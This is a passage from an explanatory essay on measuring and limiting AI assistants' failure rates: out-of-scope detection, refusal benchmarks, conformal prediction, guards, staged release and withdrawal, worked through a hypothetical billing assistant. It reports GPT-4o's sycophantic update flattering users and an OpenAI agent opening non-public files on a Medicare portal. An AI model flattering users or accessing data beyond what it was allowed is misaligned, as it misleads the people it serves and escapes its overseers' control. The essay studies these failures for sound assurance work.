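| Permitted subjects | Share of customers served | Failure rate among them |
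|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 1.8% |
| Bills and cancellations | 92% | 1.0% |
| Bills only | 80% | 0.5% |

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the conversations that start with an ordinary bill turn into disputes, and the assistant carries on. If it fails in 12 per cent of these, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5 per cent to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12, or about 1.1 per cent. This small share of disputes doubles the failure rate because disputes are difficult, which is why the company excluded them.

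The customers the assistant turns away still need an answer. If staff make serious mistakes in 5 per cent of disputes, handing disputes to them prevents 7 failures in every 100 disputes. If they make mistakes in 15 per cent, the company's measured failure rate for the assistant still improves, but customers are worse off. A fair assessment therefore compares the assistant and staff together with the realistic alternative, as Waymo compares its cars with the people who would otherwise be driving.

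### Losing what people pay for

Restricting use reduces the generality that people pay for in a general-purpose model. Someone who uses an open assistant to plan a holiday, correct a letter and understand a blood test would get little from one that only explains phone bills. With strict enough limits, a general-purpose model becomes an ordinary narrow product, and perhaps an expensive one.

A model can remain general-purpose even if each claim about its failure rate covers only one use. The phone company, a hospital and a travel agent could all use the same model, each with its own users, documents, permitted actions and failure limit. Habli and colleagues similarly separate the argument about a general-purpose model, which covers its dangerous capabilities and safeguards, from the argument about the system in which a company uses it. Tests of the model can provide evidence for several products,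 but each product also needs evidence from its own use.

Established safety practice already ties safety claims to specific conditions of use. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard that defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and railways and offshore oil followed after major accidents. Critics point out that there is little solid evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and Habli and colleagues accept that they can become paperwork. Clearly written conditions of use are useful only if the company tests the system under those conditions and keeps to them.

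Evidence can fall short even when the domain is clear, as US rules for driverless cars show. IIHS reports that federal regulators require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was present. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In 2025 the regulators also raised the damage threshold for a reportable crash, so counts from before and after the change are hard to compare. Waymo says that RAVE, a checklist of good practice for such comparisons, is becoming an international standard. A similar rule for AI products would need to make companies report the number of conversations as well as the number of failures in each domain.

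Making separate claims also takes more tests than making one. Suppose the provider of the open assistant picks 20 common uses and wants to show that the failure rate in each is below 2.5 per cent. If each use must complete 119 conversations without a failure, a use with a failure rate of exactly 2.5 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If all 20 uses had that failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, the provider needs about 237 conversations without a failure for each use, or 4,740 altogether.

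A provider can afford to estimate a separate failure rate for each of 20 uses, and users would learn far more from those rates than from a single average. But if the 20 uses make up 60 per cent of all messages, the provider has no failure rate for the other 40 per cent. It can block those messages, which would remove much of what its customers pay for, or allow them and say plainly that its failure rates don't apply.

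## Recognising inputs outside the permitted conditions

Limiting the billing assistant to certain subjects lowers its failure rate only if the software notices when a conversation falls outside them. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations do, a detector misses 5 per cent of those, and the assistant fails on 30 per cent of the ones it missed. These conversations alone produce a failure probability of

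$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0003$$

or 3 in 10,000. A model that never failed inside its domain would still fail this often. The phone company can ignore this floor under its limit of 2.5 per cent. But to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need a detector that missed fewer than 1.7 per cent of outside conversations, even with a perfect model.

The 30 per cent has to be the failure rate on the conversations the detector missed. These probably look more like permitted questions than other outside conversations, so the assistant may handle them better or worse than the rest. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a risk even if correct. For example, an assistant meant only to explain the settings of a clinical research system might break the rules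 by recommending a treatment. If the phone company counted every answer to an outside question as a failure, and the assistant answered all the questions the detector missed, the floor would rise to 10 in 10,000.

A detector can catch every input outside the permitted conditions simply by rejecting all inputs. For this reason, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, warns that its detection rates show only how readily models reject documents. An assessor also needs to know how many permitted inputs the detector wrongly rejects.

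### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Many detectors score how much an input differs from the permitted ones and reject it if the score is above a threshold. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built one that learns only from acceptable prompts. Three small language models turn each prompt into lists of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then checks whether a new prompt lies among the acceptable ones and how densely they surround it. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive messages in the OffensEval benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of acceptable prompts, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method.

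However, the offensive messages were tweets, while the acceptable prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, so the detector could have been telling tweets from instructions rather than offensive messages from acceptable ones.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the phone company's problem. Its detector uses the numbers a language model computes as it reads a request, before it writes an answer. The test used bank customers' questions of 77 kinds, with 38 kinds treated as permitted and 39 as outside. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the outside questions, the best version of the detector wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the permitted ones, while the five other methods rejected between 81 and 99.7 per cent of them. When the permitted inputs were film reviews and the outside ones came from a translation dataset, the best version rejected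 no reviews.

The best version had an advantage over most of the others because it was trained on examples of outside inputs as well as permitted ones. The phone company can collect such examples for subjects it has decided to exclude, but not for subjects nobody has thought of. The experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, so a newer one might do better.

An error rate of 18 per cent would create a lot of extra work for staff. If the phone company used such a detector on its 4,000 conversations a day, it would send them about 700 permitted questions to stop 76 that were outside the permitted conditions.

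### When a detector can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any learning method could solve this problem in general. The method is trained only on permitted inputs and must later distinguish them from outside inputs of an unknown kind. Their paper defines detection as learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the method's error approaches the lowest achievable by any detector of the chosen type. This must hold for every combination of permitted and outside inputs under consideration.

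If the same input can be either permitted or outside, this is generally impossible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are outside, $R_{\text{in}}$ the share of permitted inputs that the detector rejects, and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of outside inputs that it accepts. Learning requires

$$\min\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}}\big] = (1-\alpha)\min R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\min R_{\text{out}}$$

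The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything has an $R_{\text{in}}$ of zero and one that rejects everything has an $R_{\text{out}}$ of zero. But no single detector can make both zero if the inputs overlap. For example, "why was I charged for May?" could come from a customer who wants an explanation or from one starting a dispute. The detector should accept the question only if explanations are the more common reason for asking it, which can't be determined from examples of permitted questions.

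Even without overlap, detectors built from standard neural networks can't learn to separate every possible pair of groups unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Short messages meet this condition, although a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 fragments. The theorem guarantees only that the error will eventually shrink as training examples are added, which is little help to a company with a few thousand examples.

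Detection is learnable under fairly mild further conditions when every outside input is at least some fixed distance from every permitted one. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they found similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are.

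In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) used a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. They proved that detection still isn't always learnable when the groups don't overlap, but that it becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between them, or if they don't overlap and the probability of inputs in one of them changes smoothly. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have such properties.

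A request for a poem is far from the billing assistant's permitted questions and should be easy to detect. A dispute that begins as a question about a bill is much closer to them, and the assistant fails most often on disputes.

### Requests outside an assistant's job

The company could also tell the model what to refuse instead of using a separate detector. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models instructions for 21 assistants, such as one for a bank and one for a human resources department. It then asked each assistant 50 questions the assistant should answer and 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions it should refuse.

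| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

If 2 per cent of conversations fall outside the domain and 30 per cent of those that get through end in failure, the overall failure rate would be at least about 1 in 10,000 with GPT-5's refusal rate and about 18 in 10,000 with Llama's. With Gemini's, the minimum would be under 1 in 100,000, but Gemini would turn away about 200 customers a day who had asked permitted questions.

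These floors are probably too low, because an exam question about chemistry is much easier to recognise than a billing dispute. Most models also refused far less often when the questions were disguised as permitted ones. Errors at the boundary can also cluster, which an assessor who tests only opening messages would miss. After Llama had answered one disguised question as a human resources assistant, it refused only 53.0 per cent of the plain exam questions that followed, down from 99.6 per cent.

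Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question, telling the model to forget the text above and return to its instructions. Llama then refused 98.4 per cent of exam questions and still accepted 98.3 per cent of permitted ones. But the same reminder cut the share of permitted questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 96.7 to 56.6 per cent, so the company has to test any such remedy on its own model.

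### Declining to answer

A question can be within the domain and still be too hard for the assistant. The company can have the assistant refer a case to staff whenever its confidence is below a threshold, so that it usually answers fewer questions but makes fewer mistakes. In the invented figures below, 4 of the 18 wrong answers come from an outdated tariff page, and the assistant's confidence is high in all four.

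| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent increases the error rate, because it removes 299 right answers and only one wrong one. The method depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones, which wasn't reliably true of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA.

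Models also try to answer questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions with false premises, missing information and similar defects. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse on average. Carefully written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

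Lei and colleagues' results for the Qwen-3 models show the same pattern, though less consistently. The seven sizes they tested both with and without reasoning refused, on average, 50 per cent of exam questions with reasoning and 70 per cent without, but two of the seven did much better with reasoning.

According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline when it can't. If so, a detector that uses these internal representations might catch questions the model would wrongly try to answer.

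### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, a guarantee that a confidence threshold lacks. Suppose the assistant must identify which of the company's 12 tariffs a question is about, and staff have already identified the right tariff for 99 past questions. The company then does the following.

1. For each past question, it calculates a score for how poorly the right tariff fits, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
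2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new question, it returns every tariff with a score no higher than the cutoff.

This works if the past questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new question's right tariff is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, with $n$ past questions and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score in place $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and

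$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will then be large. The assistant could answer when the set contains only one tariff and otherwise ask the customer which one they have.

However, the guarantee is an average over all questions. If the assistant answers only when the set contains a single tariff, which happens for 60 per cent of questions, and all the errors are among those questions, then 5 / 60, or about 8 per cent, of its answers are wrong. The average can also conceal a higher error rate for one type of question. Suppose the sets contain the right tariff for 97 per cent of ordinary questions and 77 per cent of those about roaming. If 10 per cent of questions are about roaming, the sets contain the right tariff for 95 per cent of all questions. If roaming rises to 30 per cent of questions in summer,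 that figure falls to 91 per cent, and the error rate nearly doubles, from 5 to 9 per cent.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for such a change with the weights $w(x)$ from importance sampling, the new frequency of each question divided by its old one. Past question $i$ then counts for a share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

of the total, and the cutoff is the score at which these shares add up to 95 per cent. The new question's own share counts as if its score were infinitely high. If 99 past questions have an average weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 10, its share is 10 / 109, or about 9 per cent. The other shares can't reach 95 per cent, so the set contains all 12 tariffs. This amounts to declining to answer, which is sensible for a question with so few precedents.

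The company has to know the weights, which is hard with free text. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that this version also assumes covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the right answers don't, and that the new mix doesn't depend on the past sample. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) extends the method to some cases where the right answers change too. But if the right answer isn't one of the 12 tariffs, no set can contain it, and the assistant's written advice has no list of possible answers.

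Li and colleagues use the same ranking argument to set their detector's threshold. With 999 permitted requests and a target of 5 per cent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a permitted request is at most 5.1 per cent. No similar limit exists for the share of requests outside the permitted conditions that the detector misses, because that share depends on what people ask.

The company also uses the rejections to test whether the traffic as a whole has changed. Suppose the detector rejects at most 5 per cent of permitted requests, and the company wants to notice a rise to 20 per cent. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 after each rejection, and by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, after each acceptance. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the company checks. Ten rejections in 50 requests would bring it to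 about 1,000.

### Guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer not to rely on the AI at all. They argue that nobody understands the inside of a learned model well enough to make up for the limits of testing, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues favour, speculative. They want a simpler component, a guard, to check what the AI does and override it if necessary. Engineers can build and verify the guard by conventional methods, and the safety claim then depends on it.

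This works well if the guard can observe everything it needs without using AI. For example, an AI might fly a drone that has to stay within a certain area. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge, regardless of why the AI steered it there.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether the car has room to stop, but it needs the positions of pedestrians, and recognising pedestrians usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

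A guard can use simpler sensing, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, but it may brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting another safety system between the AI and the guard, as nuclear plants do between normal control and emergency shutdown. That system may use AI, because it is there to make emergency braking rare and the safety claim still depends on the guard.

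Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operational domain into very small domains, each with its own guard. In dense traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, the guard could use cameras without AI to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. Each guard has less to perceive than one that must work on every road. But another component has to recognise which small domain the car is in, and engineers have to verify that component too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task might be simple enough to do without AI. They support this with engineering arguments, so a developer would still have to show that it works for a particular car.

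### What a guard can check for the billing assistant

The billing assistant can't alter accounts, so it needs no guard against issuing a wrong refund. If the company let it issue refunds, a guard could block any refund over €50 by checking only the amount. Engineers could verify that this check works for every possible amount, whatever the customer had written. But a €50 refund in each of the day's 4,000 conversations would still cost €200,000, so the company would need a daily limit as well. The guard would also allow a €40 refund that the customer wasn't owed, unless it could check the reason for the refund.

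Some of what the assistant writes is also checkable. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't matter how an AI produced a plan or code if an independent tool can verify the result. A conventional program could compare the prices and dates in a reply with the company's records. It couldn't check a sentence such as "you can cancel today without a fee", because its truth depends on the contract and on what the customer means by "cancel".

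| Requirement | What the guard has to know | Can a conventional program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds stay within a limit | The amount and earlier refunds | Yes |
| Prices are current | The tariff list and the numbers in the reply | Mostly |
| The assistant promises no refund | What each sentence commits the company to | No |
| The advice is right for this customer | The contract, the policy and the customer's situation | No |

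For the last two requirements, the guard would need its own language model, and the company would have to estimate that model's failure rate too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a system in which a language model repeatedly criticised and improved its own output while extracting data from scientific papers. About 10 per cent of what it extracted was wrong, which would be far above a limit of 2.5 per cent. They accept that statistically valid testing may be enough for systems that don't put lives at risk, if its assumptions hold. The phone company would have to rely on such testing to judge whether its assistant's advice is true.

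The open chat assistant has the same division on a larger scale. Its provider can use guards to limit which files it changes and how much money it spends, but not to check whether its answers on every subject are true.

The phone company can create very small domains without AI by giving customers buttons. Someone who presses "payment date" sees a date taken directly from the account, and the software has no text to interpret. Suppose buttons handle 60 per cent of conversations, all of them permitted. The outside questions are still 2 per cent of all conversations, but they now make up 5 per cent of the free-text ones. If the detector and the assistant perform as before, the floor among free-text conversations is 7.5 in 10,000. For the service as a whole it is still 3 in 10,000, because the buttons haven't removed any outside questions.

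## Finding and fixing failures after release

Even after an assessor has tested a model, restricted its use and added guards, some failures will appear only when people start using it. A developer can plan for this by releasing the model to a few people first, watching for failures, fixing them, and then letting more people in. The exact failure rate before release then matters less than how many failures happen before a fix:

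$$\text{failures before a fix} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{demands per day} \times \text{days until the fix}$$

Suppose the open chat assistant handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million goes wrong in a particular way. If the provider takes three days to fix the fault, 300 conversations fail in the meantime. The phone company handles 4,000 conversations a day, so at the same failure rate it would expect one such failure every 250 days.

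The days until the fix include the time before anyone notices the failure. If one affected user in a hundred reports it, about 100 failures will happen before the first report, whatever the failure rate. The open assistant reaches that number in a day, and three more days for the repair bring the total to about 400. The phone company would wait about 68 years for its first report. It will probably hear about such a rare fault from its supplier instead, since every copy of the model has the same weakness.

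Whether 400 failures are acceptable depends on whether the provider can undo the harm. If each one costs a user €20, the provider can repay the €8,000, but it can't take back a private message it has shown to a stranger. Even one catastrophe of the kind that worries Russell would be too many, and fixing the system quickly afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. Releasing and fixing can protect people from such a catastrophe only if the same fault causes milder failures first and the developer acts on them.

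### Faults that give a warning

Bishop (2013) applies this idea to aircraft in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?* By his account, realistic testing can show a rate of about one failure in 10,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on an aircraft caused a catastrophe that often, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had about 40, from all causes. Bishop argues that an assessor should also count two further protections: pilots and backup systems stop most dangerous software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers remove faults once they have appeared.

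Suppose each failure leads to a successful repair with probability $p_{\text{fix}}$ and to an accident with probability $p_{\text{acc}}$. If there are $N$ dangerous faults, and the whole fleet stays on the ground during repairs, then over the fleet's lifetime

$$\text{expected failures} \le \frac{N}{p_{\text{fix}}} \qquad \text{expected accidents} \le \frac{N\,p_{\text{acc}}}{p_{\text{fix}}}$$

In Bishop's hypothetical example, a system has one fault, engineers fix it after one failure in ten, and one failure in a thousand causes an accident. The expected totals are then at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. These limits don't depend on the failure rate, because a fault that causes failures more often is also found sooner. If the fleet keeps flying during a three-month repair, the limits rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

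Bishop converts this into 1.3 accidents per billion flying hours over five years, compared with 100 per billion without repairs. He seems to have counted twice as many flying hours as his assumptions imply, so the rate with repairs should be about 2.6 per billion. Repairs would still reduce accidents almost 40-fold. He acknowledges that regulators don't currently accept this type of argument, and that early passengers could face a higher risk than later ones.

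The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model, which may have a huge number of faults. If it had one fault for each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second car, and the same chance of a successful repair, the bound would be a million failures. A chat assistant also has no pilot between it and its user who could stop a failure from becoming a catastrophe. If every failure were a catastrophe, the bound for a single fault would be ten catastrophes.

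### What a record of repairs can show

Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to estimate a program's present failure rate and predict how it will change. In a simple version, fault $i$ causes failures at a rate $\lambda_i$, and developers remove it the first time it does. The chance that it is still there after running time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda_i T}$, so the expected failure rate is

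$$\Lambda(T) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}$$

Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and after 130 it was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. If that trend continued, a further tenfold improvement would require about 80 times as much testing as the system had already undergone.

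Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure every five years and 100 faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, like the rarest third in Adams's IBM study. Zhao compares these two kinds of fault. The formula gives the following.

| Years of running | Failures per year from the frequent fault | Failures per year from the 100 rare faults | Total |
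|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.220 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

A thousand computers together accumulate a thousand years of running time in one year. By then, the developers will have repaired the frequent fault and about 18 of the rare ones. Repairing the frequent fault accounts for almost all the improvement, so customers can learn very little from a count of 19 repairs about how much safer the program is.

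A repair can also do more harm than good. If a fault causes a failure only once every 5,000 years, and repairing it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that causes one every five years, the developers would do better to leave the original fault alone.

Most growth models assume that every repair works, or they average out the effects of bad repairs. Littlewood and Strigini think this isn't good enough for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. To be confident that a repair did no damage, developers have to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

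The models also assume that future use resembles the use in which the failures occurred. No single model is accurate for every program, but developers can check which one has predicted a particular program's failures well so far.

### Repairing a language model

If a conventional program miscalculates refunds, an engineer can often fix the few lines responsible and leave the rest alone. In a language model, the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, so retraining the model on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

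In an earlier example, the billing assistant failed on half of private customers' cancellation questions, which make up 2 per cent of use, and on 1 per cent of questions about a higher bill, which make up 70 per cent. Its overall failure rate was 1.7 per cent. Suppose retraining cuts the failures on cancellations to 5 per cent but raises those on higher bills to 2.5 per cent. The overall rate is then

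$$0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.025 = 0.0185$$

or 1.85 per cent. If the company repeats only the cancellation tests, it will see a tenfold improvement and miss the fact that the assistant has become slightly worse overall.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate go up and down without a clear decline. This would undermine any reliability growth model that assumes repairs reduce failures.

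A filter is quicker to add and easier to remove. For instance, the company could block every reply that promises a cancellation refund. But the model's underlying error about refunds would remain, and might appear in a form the filter doesn't recognise, such as a wrong estimate of the customer's final bill. Even retraining may not remove the underlying problem. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment Corrections* that training a model on people's feedback can steer it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

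The company could also go back to the previous version. This is often the safest immediate fix because that version already has a track record, but it also brings back the version's old faults.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

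The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the positive results.

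The trial with a small group of users was a staged release, but it didn't stop the update because it relied heavily on users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. A staged release can catch a failure only if the people or systems judging the outputs can recognise it.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even an episode of about five days could affect a great many of them. Restoring the old version couldn't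 undo what people had already done on the new version's advice.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### Failures that take longer to notice

Users can see flattery in the reply. Other failures are harder to spot, such as Anthropic's misrouting fault, described earlier, which lasted a month.

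The delay can be longer when an agent acts out of users' sight. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

If the provider of the open assistant noticed its one-in-a-million failure after one day and fixed it in three more, the failure would occur 400 times. If the provider took 44 days to notice it, the failure would occur 4,700 times, and a faster repair would prevent at most 300 of those.

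These three cases aren't enough to estimate how long developers usually take. They also include only failures that a company eventually found and disclosed, so the typical delay could be longer.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that releases a model gradually has to decide how much more use a clean record justifies. Bishop and colleagues offer a conservative way to calculate this, developed mainly for self-driving cars. They ask how likely a system is to get through the next period without a mishap, instead of trying to prove that its failure rate is extremely low for its whole life.

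Let $P$ be the assessor's confidence, before release, that the system will never cause a particular mishap. If the system is faulty after all, let $x$ be the chance that it would have got through the past period without one. When the next period contains $k$ times as many demands as the past one, the chance of a mishap in it is at most

$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{(1-P)\,(x - x^{1+k})}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

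The worst case is an intermediate failure rate, as in Bishop's bound for repaired programs. The table shows how confident the assessor must be before release to reach a given confidence in the next period.

| Next period compared with the past one | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as many demands | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| As many | 67% | 82% | 96% |
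| Five times as many | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as many | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose the phone company wants 95 per cent confidence that its assistant won't reveal one customer's details to another. The software gives the assistant only the logged-in customer's records, so the company might be 82 per cent confident that this will never happen. After 1,000 conversations without a disclosure, it can allow 1,000 more, then 2,000, then 4,000, as long as no disclosure occurs.

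Each step carries a risk of at most 5 per cent, but the total risk across all steps can reach 18 per cent, because that was the company's initial doubt. Going slowly helps because, if a disclosure happens, few others will follow before the company can react.

A record without failures covers less future time when traffic is growing. Suppose such a record justifies confidence in five times as much further use. If traffic is constant, one year without a failure covers the next five years. If a fleet of cars starts from nothing and adds the same number of cars each month, one year covers only about the next year and a half. If a chat service's traffic doubles every month, its record covers only about the next 2.6 months, however long the service has been running.

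Strigini (2025) illustrates why a clean record is valuable even when engineers believe they have already proved a system safe. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that a mishap happens once in 10 million missions, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they are wrong and it happens once in 100. The overall chance per mission is then

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

or about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it due to the doubt about their proof. After 1,000 missions without a mishap, even a pessimist who puts the 10 per cent doubt at the worst possible failure rate gets a chance of only about 4 in 100,000 for the next mission.

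The method's main weakness is that it requires confidence that the mishap will never happen. Nobody is confident that a general-purpose model will never give a false answer, so the phone company can use the method for disclosures but not for wrong advice. Bishop and colleagues note that confidence in a very low failure rate can temporarily replace confidence in a rate of zero. For example, if an assessor has some confidence that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, the approximation works for roughly the first million kilometres of test driving. After that, the risk of an accident at that rate becomes too large to ignore.

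A single accident also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because an early accident is a strong sign that something is wrong. But even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident if it drives far enough.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Customers who volunteer for a trial may ask easier questions than those who join later, and the trial may attract no attackers.

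Some of the old evidence may carry over to new conditions, but probably not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with self-driving cars. An assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence in the system and 90 per cent confidence that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. After 200 driving scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, confidence in the system reaches 84.4 per cent. Another 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old conditions raise it only to 89.9 per cent, and adding more of them barely raises it further.

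### Restricting or withdrawing a model

While a developer works on a repair, it can restrict the model to reduce the number of failures. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction for models that developers run on their own servers. The billing assistant examples show how each one would change the number of failures before a fix.

| Restriction | Billing assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
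| Certain users | Block accounts that keep asking for other customers' records | Fewer hostile conversations |
| Amount of use | Limit each customer to 20 messages a day | Fewer chances to fail |
| Features | Block replies that mention refunds | Lower failure rate |
| Permitted uses | Send all disputes to staff | Fewer difficult conversations |
| Shutdown | Have staff answer everything | No further failures by the assistant |

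A developer can combine these measures, for example by keeping the service open only to approved customers, such as emergency services, while it investigates. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance who can order a restriction and what should trigger it. They suggest automatic triggers for failures that spread quickly and human decisions for cases the triggers miss or that need careful thought.

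Shutting a model down becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. If the phone company shut down its assistant, it would need 100 staff to replace it, assuming each could handle 40 conversations a day. A sudden shutdown could do much more serious harm to a hospital or an emergency service, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks with such customers beforehand.

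A company that withdraws its model may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives could make it easier for companies to withdraw a model. None of these restrictions works well once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people can keep running their own copies.

Reporting rules put some limit on how long a developer can wait to report an incident. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, gives developers of the most powerful models two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's 2025 law on frontier models allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent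 risk of death or serious injury. Both sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they can shorten a delay like the one between August and 10 September in the Medicare case, but not the weeks before OpenAI knew of the problem.
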